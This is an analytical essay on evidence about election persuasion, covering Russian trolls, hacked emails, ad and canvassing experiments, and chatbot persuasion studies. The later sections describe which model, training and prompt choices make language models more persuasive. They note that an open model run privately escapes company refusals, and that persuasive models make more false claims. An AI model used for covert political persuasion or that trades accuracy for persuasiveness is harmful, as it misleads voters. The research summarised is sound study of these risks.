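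The researchers compared betting odds on and around 15 Russian holidays between November 2014 and November 2016. On PredictIt, a market where only Americans could bet on the election, the Republicans' implied chance of winning fell by about one percentage point on the holidays, and the Democrats' rose by about the same amount. Odds on an older market in Iowa changed similarly. American holidays had no such effect. If a 35% reduction in trolling shifts the odds by one point, a complete stop might shift them by about three.

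These are points of probability, and they correspond to much smaller changes in the expected vote margin. Suppose bettors expected a tied election, with a standard deviation of six points in the final margin. A change of only 0.15 points in the expected margin would then alter each side's chance of winning by one point. Even the three-point change would correspond to less than half a point of margin.

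This method can detect the wider effects that the surveys missed. It works only if Russian holidays affect American betting solely through Russian interference. That seems reasonable in principle, although the interference may have included more than trolling. Almond and colleagues mention a security firm's report that a group of hackers it linked to the Russian government also seemed to stop work on Russian holidays.

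However, with only 15 holidays, coincidences matter. In 2016, Defender of the Fatherland Day coincided with Nevada's Republican caucuses and International Women's Day with the Michigan primary, and on Russia Day a gunman killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub. The dates are also a poor match for Trump's campaign. Roughly half the holidays came before he announced his candidacy in June 2015. Only one fell between mid-June 2016 and the election, on 4 November, and the researchers left it out because the betting data ended too soon afterwards.

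The odds also changed on the day itself and then recovered, which is strange if the trolls were changing votes. A voter they had won over in April would be unlikely to abandon Trump on 1 May because the trolls were off work. But bettors might react that quickly if they were watching Twitter and the Democrats briefly seemed to be doing better there. In that case, the trolls would have affected some gamblers' guesses about the election without changing any votes.

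The researchers found no holiday effect on odds for the 2020 election, but that test covered only eight holidays, very early in the campaign. They also found none on stock prices or on the general mood of English-language tweets, though political trolls would not necessarily have much effect on either.

### Hacked emails and the news

The best-known argument that Russia helped Trump win relies more on stolen emails than on trolls. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a communication scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made it in her 2018 book *Cyberwar*. Russian military intelligence hacked the Democratic National Committee and John Podesta, Clinton's campaign chairman, and WikiLeaks published their emails. Researchers call this a hack-and-leak operation. Unlike ordinary trolling, it can use real documents, which journalists have a reason to report.

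Jamieson argues that the leaks changed what the news covered at important moments. On 7 October 2016, The Washington Post published a recording of Trump boasting about grabbing women. Within an hour, WikiLeaks began releasing Podesta's emails, which gave journalists a Clinton story to run alongside it. The emails included extracts from her private paid speeches, and moderators used these for questions in the last two presidential debates. In survey data, Jamieson found that people who watched those debates were more likely to think that Clinton said one thing in public and another in private.

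Jamieson also stresses how many voters were undecided. Ruck writes that 13% made their final choice in the last week, when the trolls posted the most, and that most of these late deciders voted for Trump.

This argument avoids the exposure problem that makes it so hard to believe the trolls mattered, because tens of millions of people watched the debates. The leaks also had at least one definite consequence. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, the chair of the Democratic National Committee, announced her resignation two days after WikiLeaks published the committee's emails.

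It is much harder to show that the leaks changed votes. People who watch debates differ from people who don't, and the moderators would have asked Clinton other awkward questions if they had not had the speeches. Near the end of the campaign, on 28 October, the FBI director, James Comey, also announced that the bureau was examining newly found emails connected with Clinton's private server. This was separate from the hack, but voters heard about "Clinton's emails" in both cases, and a survey can't easily separate the two effects. Some late deciders were probably also Republicans who disliked Trump but voted for him in the end anyway. Jamieson concludes that Russian interference probably decided the election, which seems too strong given how many other things could have decided such a close one.

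The effect of a leak also depends on how the news media respond. In May 2017, someone published thousands of emails from Emmanuel Macron's campaign two days before the final round of the French presidential election. The electoral commission asked the media not to report their contents, most of the French press complied, and Macron won with 66% of the vote. He already had a large lead, so the case does not show how much the restraint mattered. But for a leak, newsworthy documents and newspaper coverage probably matter more than thousands of fake accounts.

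Some of the best evidence that foreign propaganda can affect votes comes from broadcasting. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media* (2018), Peisakhin and Rozenas compared parts of Ukraine that could receive Russian television with parts that could not. They estimated that reception substantially increased support for pro-Russian parties and candidates in 2014. The effect was greatest among people who already leaned towards Russia, and the broadcasts sometimes backfired with people who strongly favoured the West. In *Cross-border media and nationalism* (2014), DellaVigna and colleagues found that Serbian radio increased the vote for extreme nationalists in Croatia by making Croatian listeners more hostile to Serbs. In both cases, people could watch or listen for hours every day and knew whose station it was. Someone who scrolls past a few troll posts gets much weaker and less frequent exposure.

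### Rallies, harassment and distrust

Operations can also have effects that opinion surveys would not measure. IRA staff persuaded real Americans to attend rallies, although turnout varied from almost nobody to hundreds, according to Mueller's report. In May 2016, two of the IRA's Facebook pages, one opposed to Islam in Texas and the other claiming to represent American Muslims, called opposing demonstrations outside the same Islamic centre in Houston. People came to both and shouted at each other across a street, which they would not have done without the IRA, even if their opinions stayed the same.

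It may be easier to get people to act on the views they already hold than to change those views. Gorodnichenko and colleagues cite a study of the 2011 protests in Russia that found the social network VK increased protest mainly by making it easier to organise, rather than by spreading information. VK's users were mostly real people, but a fake organiser can also use a social network to bring protesters together.

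Harassment can affect what the public hears even if it persuades no one. In 2014, the Finnish journalist Jessikka Aro began to investigate pro-Russian trolls, and she then faced years of abuse and false stories about her. She eventually left Finland for a time. In 2018, a Helsinki court convicted the founder of a pro-Russian website and a pro-Russian activist of offences against her. Aro kept reporting, but a survey cannot count any articles that other journalists decided not to write after seeing what happened to her.

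The belief that an operation succeeded can also do damage. The journalist Max Boot titled a 2018 Washington Post column *Without the Russians, Trump wouldn't have won*. He reports that Trump called the interference story an excuse for the Democrats' defeat, and that Trump's press secretary said US intelligence agencies had concluded that it made no difference. But the agencies' public assessment in January 2017 expressly did not estimate the effect on the result, and both sides were much more certain than the evidence allowed.

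For *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention*, Tomz and Weeks (2020) ran experiments in which Americans read about hypothetical foreign interference in US elections. Participants were more likely to lose faith in democracy if the foreign country had helped the opposing party than if it had helped their own. Even fairly modest interference divided them along party lines. Because participants were responding to descriptions of interference, this effect does not depend on the propaganda persuading anyone. But the experiments measured only immediate reactions, and real scandals compete with other news.

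### What the operators claim

The Doppelgänger operation shows how operators can encourage the belief that they are effective. Since 2022, it has copied the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *Le Monde*, filled the copies with pro-Russian articles and used fake accounts to spread links to them. A Moscow company, the Social Design Agency, ran much of it for the Russian government. In 2024, European news organisations obtained many of the company's internal files.

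The files include a claim that the company posted 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, but this figure only measures the company's output. The company needed to persuade Russian officials to keep paying, who would have had difficulty checking how a German voter felt about a Facebook comment.

Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, examined the files for *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* (2024). He found that the company also collected Western news stories and official reports about Doppelgänger and presented them to its funders as proof of success. Even articles that described the fake sites as crude and little read were evidence that Germans were paying attention. In Rid's view, this worried Western coverage helped the campaign more than anything the company had made itself.

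## How much do ordinary political campaigns change minds?

The officials who paid for Doppelgänger had no good way to check whether it changed anyone's mind. Ordinary election campaigns can check by sending leaflets or canvassers to a random half of a list of voters, then surveying everyone and comparing the two halves. Researchers have run dozens of these experiments, mostly in the United States. Candidates usually have more money than troll operations and can work in the open, so their results are a useful benchmark for covert campaigns. Even well-funded campaigns win over very few voters when a Republican faces a Democrat.

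Political scientists call this finding minimal effects, and it goes back to the 1940s. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University repeatedly interviewed the same people in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign, and published the results as *The People's Choice*. Only about 8% of the people switched from one party to the other, though the researchers had expected to see propaganda change votes. For roughly half, the campaign just reinforced a choice they had already made.

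That study had no control group. If both parties' campaigns were equally persuasive, each could have won over thousands of voters while the totals hardly changed. Partly for this reason, most later reviews rejected the idea that campaigns have minimal effects. A randomised experiment avoids this problem, because the other side doesn't know which voters are in which group and can't aim its replies at only one.

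### Leaflets, phone calls and canvassers

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines the results of 40 field experiments on leaflets, phone calls, canvassing and adverts. It averages them separately for different kinds of election, giving more weight to more precise studies.

| Type of election and timing | Average change in vote share, in points | 95% interval |
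|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Primary | 4.5 | −1.4 to 10.4 |
| Ballot measure | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

The unrounded figure in the top row is 0.13 points, or about one extra vote for every 800 people contacted. Kalla and Broockman's most optimistic reading of the evidence is one extra vote for every 175. Some of the experiments used official vote counts instead of surveys, and their average effect was −0.02 points.

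Face-to-face conversation does more than other methods to get people to vote, so it might also persuade them. The eight existing studies of personal contact close to election day were too imprecise to show whether it does. Their average effect was −2 points, with a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine more studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, a national canvassing organisation, and found an average effect of zero. The voters had noticed the message, since a canvasser had talked to them at their door about the issue they cared about most. Few had received a similar visit from anyone else. The canvassers were also competent, since the same organisation did persuade voters in a 2015 primary.

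### Television and online adverts

Kalla and Broockman had less evidence on adverts. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 adverts on a total of 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, a new sample of Americans saw either one or two current campaign adverts or a car insurance advert, and then answered questions about the candidates.

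On average, an advert changed a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one viewer in twenty moving by one point. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, with an interval from about −0.7 to 2.1. The NYU researchers used an advertising effect of the same size as a comparison for Russian trolls.

Coppock and his co-authors found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on some people. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally, and attacks worked about as well as praise. Their later *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* gives the largest favourable result for any advert in any week as 0.43 scale points, but with 59 experiments, chance alone will make a few adverts look unusually good.

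These people had agreed to watch the adverts and answered questions straight afterwards. In *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, Nickerson and Rogers (2020) argue that such experiments probably overstate what campaigns achieve, because they isolate one message from everything else voters hear. Results for chatbots, which the next section compares with adverts, have the same problem.

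Field experiments have the opposite weakness, since they often test only one leaflet or a few adverts, which may be too little to have a measurable effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested many more adverts. In 2020, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million over eight months on online adverts against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. It showed an average of 754 adverts to each person in the experiment, except for a random control group. Acronym had picked the 2 million people, including the control group, because they seemed persuadable and mostly paid little attention to politics.

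Public records show who voted but not how, so the researchers could measure only turnout. The adverts' estimated effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who probably leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who probably leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant.

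Acronym spent $4.46 per voter, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. At that price, the roughly $150,000 that Russia spent on Facebook adverts in 2016 would have covered about 34,000 voters. An effect of 0.3 percentage points would have stopped about 100 of them from voting. Aggarwal and colleagues call it implausible that those adverts changed turnout enough to affect the result. Their comparison leaves out the Internet Research Agency's ordinary posts, which cost nothing to publish and reached far more people.

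### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Meta let academics experiment on volunteers' feeds around the 2020 election. In one experiment, reported in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), the company removed all political adverts from some people's feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users who kept the adverts saw an average of 23 a week.

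After the election, the researchers found no significant differences in knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, opinions of Trump, turnout or votes. For most of the attitudes, they could rule out effects larger than 0.043 SD, which is about one point on a 0 to 100 scale if answers have an SD of 25.

The researchers could say much less about votes. They write that the data rule out effects on voting for Trump of more than 0.027 "percentage points", but the unit appears to be wrong. They scored a Trump vote as 1 and a Biden vote as −1, so 0.027 means a change of 2.7 points in the margin between them. In another analysis, they estimated that the adverts gained each party two net votes, equivalent to one person switching sides, per 100 of its own supporters on Facebook, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2 net votes. The study therefore can't distinguish between adverts that did nothing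 and adverts that worked slightly better than those Coppock and colleagues tested.

Researchers in the same project also changed the rest of the feed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed some users the newest posts first instead of the posts Meta's software would have chosen. These users spent much less time on the platforms. A larger share of what they saw was political or came from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Attitudes also stayed the same when researchers removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*.

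In another experiment, Allcott and Gentzkow (2024), in *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election*, had people stop using Facebook or Instagram before the election. Those who stopped took part in politics less, mainly online. Leaving Facebook may have made people slightly less likely to vote for Trump, but the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

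All of these experiments took place around the same presidential election, when most Americans had firm opinions about Trump. The results might have been different for a less famous politician.

### Why campaigns persuade so few people

Party loyalty is the most obvious reason general-election campaigns change few minds. Voters can see each candidate's party on the ballot, and most already agree with their own party on the issues they care about. A Democrat who learns that the Democratic candidate supports a higher minimum wage has no reason to change sides. Kalla and Broockman note that campaigns now have fewer "cross-pressured" voters to persuade, such as Republicans who support abortion rights.

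By the last weeks of a campaign, people have also heard most of the arguments from the news and the other side, and have forgotten the ones that didn't interest them. *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small* (Broockman and Kalla, 2023) tested this explanation by showing 291 messages to a total of 113,742 people during the 2020 campaign. Messages worked better when they contained more information and when they were about the candidate people knew less about. Some people decided to vote against their own party. This suggests that voters respond to new information but have little left to learn late in a presidential race. By the same reasoning, a false claim that is new and believable might persuade more people than another post repeating what they have heard on television.

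Persuasion also fades quickly. In January 2006, researchers and Texas governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign randomised when and where his television adverts ran. Kalla and Broockman calculate that the adverts raised his vote by 5.4 points at first, but their later estimate was −0.2. In an experiment with leaflets, the estimated effect fell similarly, from 3.0 points to −0.7. Kalla and Broockman think that early messages briefly draw attention to one consideration, which the rest of the campaign then crowds out. An operation meant to change an election result, and not just opinion months earlier, faces the same problem.

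Campaigns often talk to people who already agree with them. By the broader of two definitions in Allcott and colleagues' study, 92% of the partisan presidential adverts shown to Democrats on Facebook supported the Democrats. Independents saw the fewest political adverts. Almost half of the presidential adverts asked for donations, and only about a quarter were meant to persuade. We therefore can't learn much from removing these adverts about how hundreds of persuasive ones would affect undecided voters. The NYU study of Russian trolls has a similar limitation.

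### When campaigns do change minds

Campaigns do better when voters have no party label to rely on. The most solid example is Kalla and Broockman's average effect of 3.2 points on ballot measures, in which people vote directly on a law. Twelve of the 23 estimates behind that average come from a single study of leaflets about measures on subjects such as redistricting and teachers' pay. Many voters had probably not thought about these questions, so a leaflet could give them an opinion without having to change one. The average effect was larger in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, but it is very uncertain because it includes a few small studies with very large estimates, one of them 42 points.

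Campaign adverts also have larger effects in races for less prominent offices. Lynn Vavreck, one of Coppock's co-authors, and two colleagues examined television adverts from 2000 to 2018 and found significantly larger effects in races such as those for the House of Representatives than in presidential ones. But Vavreck also told The New Republic that "there are no game-changers" in campaign advertising.

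A campaign can sometimes find persuadable voters by experimenting early. Working America did this in several states in 2016, then sent its canvassers to the kinds of people who had responded. In a brief for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the usual targeting. The approach did not find persuadable groups in every race. A covert operation would have trouble copying it because it would need to survey the same voters before and after contacting them.

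Longer conversations can have more lasting effects. Broockman and Kalla's *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016) studied canvassers in Florida who spent about ten minutes asking voters to talk about times when other people had judged them for being different. Three months later, these voters still had more positive attitudes towards transgender people than a control group. In a 2020 study of similar conversations with thousands of voters, the average effect was about 0.08 SD and lasted at least four months. That is no larger than the effect of the imaginary bridge thread, but unlike the effect of Perry's adverts, it didn't vanish. However, these conversations were about attitudes to a group of people, and the same method may not change whom voters choose for president.

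Partisan television can also change people's views, at least while they keep watching. Broockman and Kalla paid some regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for a month in 2020 (*Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, 2025). The sample was about 800 people who watched an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% of them were Republicans (CJR, *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*, 2022). Those who switched to CNN learned more about Covid-19 and became more moderate on some issues. Most of the changes faded after the payments stopped and people went back to Fox. Even strong partisans can apparently be persuaded, but it took many hours of television.

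The largest recent effects from social media come from an experiment with online creators. Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How social media creators shape mass politics*, recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and asked some of them to follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. To make sure people watched, the researchers offered some of them $20 every two weeks for passing a quiz on the videos. People who followed progressive creators moved left by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Followers of those who mostly talked about politics also became several points more likely to say they had voted for Kamala Harris. Some effects had shrunk by January.

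Creators who rarely mentioned politics changed people's policy views about as much as overtly political ones did, although only a fifth of their videos were political. Their followers also trusted them more. The operators of the data centre campaign similarly asked for trustworthy personas with a daily life. However, Chmel and colleagues used real people on video, most of whom had hundreds of thousands of followers, and paid participants to watch them closely. Some of the effects also look larger because the comparison group, who followed creators with no interest in politics, moved to the right. They may have done so because they were spending more time on social media while conservative posts were doing well there.

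In nearly all of these cases, people either started with few opinions about the subject or gave the message far more attention than they would an advert. Neither was true of most people who had Russian troll posts in their feeds in 2016.

### Could such small effects decide an election?

Coppock says in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects as small as those he measured could decide a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If Al Gore had persuaded 269 Bush voters there to switch, he would have won. At one vote per 800 people contacted, that would have meant contacting about 215,000 people, which a presidential campaign can easily do.

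But few elections are that close. Trump won Wisconsin by 22,748 votes in 2016, and Clinton would have needed about 11,400 of his voters to switch. If one in 800 people contacted had switched, she would have had to contact 9.1 million people, in a state with fewer than 6 million. At the optimistic rate of one in 175, she would have had to contact about 2 million, or two thirds of everyone who voted.

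The objection is correct about very close elections, but it doesn't make the change in opinion any larger. A rainstorm or a badly designed ballot paper could also have decided Florida. Operators can't know years in advance which election will be close enough, so they may have no accounts ready in the right state. Small effects matter more to campaigns that can buy them cheaply. Allcott and colleagues could not rule out that $1,000 of Facebook adverts gained as many as 30 net votes, compared with about six in an earlier study of television adverts. Political adverts may therefore be worth buying even if experiments can't detect their effects.

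### What about exposure over many years?

Field experiments might also miss effects that build up slowly. Suppose ten years of partisan posts have made everyone in a country angrier. An experiment that hides the posts from half the people for six weeks may find no difference, because both halves remain angry.

The best recent evidence for this objection comes from an experiment on X. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid about 5,000 American users to use one type of feed for seven weeks in 2023. They randomly assigned each person either X's algorithm, which selects and orders posts, or a list of the newest posts from accounts the person followed. Among people who had previously used the list, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on policy and current events. They were also 5.5 percentage points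 more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. But people who had been using the algorithm did not move back to the left when they switched it off.

Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm showed people conservative activists, whom they followed and kept seeing after they turned it off. If Facebook worked in a similar way, the Meta experiments would have missed any effect its feed had before 2020. But the change on X was limited to views on particular issues, and party loyalties stayed the same. Only a quarter of the participants had chosen the simple list, and they may not have been typical.

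The order of posts can also affect how people feel about the other party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). This changed participants' ratings of the opposing party by about two points out of 100.

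Studies of television can cover longer periods. Fox News started in 1996 and reached some American towns years before others. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compared these towns and found that by 2000, Republicans had gained 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where the channel was available. That figure includes people who never watched, so the effect on viewers must have been considerably larger unless they persuaded many of their neighbours. Together with the studies of Russian and Serbian broadcasts, this study is good evidence that a source people return to for years can change how they vote.

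It is much less clear that this applies to scattered posts from strangers. At the rate of October 2016, nine out of ten people in the NYU sample would have received an average of about 330 Russian troll posts in ten years. Acronym showed the average voter more than twice as many adverts in eight months.

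## How persuasive are language models in experiments?

Unlike an advert or a leaflet, a language model can answer the person reading it. People who discuss politics with one in an experiment usually change their views more than people who watch a campaign advert, though how much more depends heavily on the subject.

The first experiments mostly had people read a text. In 2024, Josh Goldstein and colleagues took articles from real covert propaganda campaigns and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write new ones making the same claims. Among more than 8,000 Americans, about 24% of those who read no article agreed with the claims, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read GPT-3's version. The claims were about subjects like drone strikes and the war in Syria, on which many readers probably had no settled view.

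Also in 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had about 2,200 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) puts the average effect of such conversations at 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. But in those experiments the model was usually arguing for the truth. Two large studies from December 2025 tested whether models could also change people's minds about politics, where both sides have a case.

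### Conversations about candidates

For *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 for Kamala Harris to 100 for Donald Trump. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates, politely and with facts, over three rounds of messages. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release about the study. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and another on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

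The table shows how far apart the two groups were after talking to opposing chatbots. The Canadian and Polish figures cover only the standard chatbot, because other participants in those countries talked to restricted versions.

| Vote | People in the experiment | Gap between the groups, in scale points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
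| Polish president | 2,118 | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Massachusetts measure, voters without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |

These gaps overstate what one side could achieve alone, because the two chatbots pushed people in opposite directions. In Canada and Poland, each chatbot moved people about five points towards its candidate. In the US, the two chatbots' effects must average about 1.5 points, half of the 2.9-point gap. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe the American effect as a gain of two to three points for the chatbot's candidate, but the regression behind the 2.9 compares the two chatbots with each other.

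The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters, partly because someone who rates Trump at 98 can hardly move closer to him. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris after talking to her chatbot, but other coverage gives that figure for Harris supporters. The paper's supplement fits the Smithsonian version better. In its regression, the groups who talked to the two chatbots differed by about 3.7 points among people who leaned strongly towards Trump (one standard deviation above the average) and by 2.1 among those who leaned equally far towards Harris.

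The researchers also asked Americans how they would vote if the election were held that day. The chatbot arguing for Harris raised the share choosing her by 2.1 percentage points, and the one arguing for Trump raised his by 1.4, compared with the same people's earlier answers. Both effects are larger, though not enormously, than the 0.7 points that Coppock and his co-authors estimated for a campaign advert. In Canada and Poland, the share who would vote for a candidate differed by 6 to 10 points depending on which chatbot people had talked to.

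The American chatbots also encouraged their own candidate's supporters to vote and discouraged the other candidate's supporters from voting. The encouragement raised people's stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points out of 100. The discouragement had no measurable effect. Some influence operations, including the Internet Research Agency's, have also tried to keep voters at home.

The Massachusetts experiment had by far the largest effects. Even strong opponents of legal psychedelics, of whom there were only 99 in total, moved 15 points towards voting yes compared with a control group. Strong supporters moved about 6 points towards voting no. Lin's team suggests that effects were smaller in the presidential race because most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump. Ordinary campaigns also do better on ballot measures than in presidential races.

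All of these votes were hypothetical. The researchers told participants about the experiment before the US election to avoid affecting real votes.

### Size, training and instructions

The other large study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, was published in *Science* the same month and examined what makes one model more persuasive than another. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 British political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for an average of nine minutes, and rated it again. The models shifted ratings by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. This is the effect of hearing arguments for one side only.

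The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions.

| Change | Extra effect, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| The same method in leading commercial models | 0.6 |
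| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Among commercial models, whose makers post-train them in different and secret ways, size had no reliable effect. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5, which is probably much larger. The two versions of GPT-4o in the table are thought to be the same size, so the 3.5-point difference between them probably comes from changes in post-training, which OpenAI has not published.

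The researchers also tried training models to persuade. Having a model imitate the 9,000 most persuasive earlier conversations made no significant difference. They had more success with a second model, called a reward model, which they trained to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's mind. The first model then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model picked one. This made Llama 3.1 8B, a free model small enough to run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

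That result matters for influence operations because an operator that runs a free model on its own computers avoids the risk of a company refusing requests or closing accounts. But the reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations in which researchers knew how people's opinions had changed, and a covert operator can't easily ask strangers on X to rate their opinions before and after an argument.

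Changing the model's instructions gave a similar improvement with much less effort. The researchers tested eight sets of instructions. A model told only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.3 points on average, compared with 10.6 for one told to concentrate on facts and evidence. Instructions to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic version, as did instructions to imitate deep canvassing, the kind of personal conversation that Broockman and Kalla found effective when human canvassers used it with voters in Florida.

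Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, training, instructions and personalisation would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. Judging by these experiments, this is near the most that was possible with the models of early 2025.

### Why facts persuade, and why many of them are wrong

When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made an average of more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the other instructions. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among everything the researchers tested, and 75% among commercial models.

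The simplest explanation is that people change their minds when they learn something new that bears on the question. Broockman and Kalla's tests of campaign messages are consistent with this, and participants in the *Science* study felt they had learned more from the more persuasive conversations. A model can also choose facts that answer the objection someone has just raised, while the writer of an advert has to guess what the objection will be. But a long list of facts may also persuade by making the model look like an expert, since nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes. These experiments can't easily separate the two explanations.

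Lin and colleagues tested the importance of facts more directly by forbidding some chatbots to use them. The gap between the two sides' groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. However, the instructions also ruled out rational argument and critical thinking. One referee called the wording "extremely lobotomizing" in the reports *Nature* published as *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. The restricted chatbots may have been less persuasive partly because they could hardly argue.

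Results from later models are less clear. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave seven newer models the same fact-based instructions and found that these did not make the models more persuasive overall. In their second experiment, the instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17 to 20 percentage points but lowered GPT-5's from 20 to 11. Conversations with more sources and statistics did not change opinions more than those with fewer.

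Chen and colleagues found that people's views changed most in conversations where the model suggested an action, such as signing a petition or calling a state representative. Their views changed least when the model spent more of the conversation rebutting them. These are correlations, and the causation could easily run the other way, since a model is more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is starting to agree with it. Newer models may also use plenty of facts without being told to, in which case the instruction to use them adds little.

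Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. An AI model rated 81% of all claims in the *Science* study as accurate, and the researchers compared its fact-checking with that of professionals. For the newer version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were rated accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the setup estimated to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, about twice the usual rate.

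False claims did not seem to be the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one Llama model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors look more like a side effect of making many claims. A model that has to make 25 claims about bus fares will probably run out of well-established ones and start using doubtful ones.

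Lin's experiments support this. Chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, but they were no more persuasive than those arguing for the opposing candidates. The exact accuracy scores deserve some caution because an AI model produced them, and some of its ratings are debatable. For example, it marked down an argument that Trump's tax reforms had led to strong growth because it left out trends that began under Barack Obama. A human economist might have called that argument one-sided instead of inaccurate.

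A chatbot that gets almost a third of its facts wrong is a legal and public relations risk for an ordinary political campaign. The operator of a fake persona has much less to lose, and can abandon the account if someone exposes it.

### How much does personalisation add?

Many people fear that AI will persuade each person with a message tailored to their weaknesses. The main evidence for this comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), in which 900 people debated an issue online with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents, both human and AI, received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

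GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal facts about the participant. It raised the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent by 81%, which means it was more persuasive than the human about 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without the facts, it had no clear advantage. The interval around the 81% was wide, from 26% to 161%. The comparison is also with people, who made little use of the same information, so measuring how much personalisation helps a model requires comparing the model's results with and without the facts.

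Hackenburg and colleagues tested personalisation with a much larger sample. They tried giving models the person's starting opinion and reasons, and they trained some models on conversations that came with nine further details about each person, including age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. None of the personalisation methods they tested added more than one point.

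Other tests of personalisation have had unclear results. In Poland, Lin and colleagues told some chatbots to use arguments that would appeal to voters in general, and these did about as well as the others. The interval is wide enough, though, that personalisation could have added as much as six points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that messages tailored to the reader were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as conflicting, and cites earlier work in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles did significantly better.

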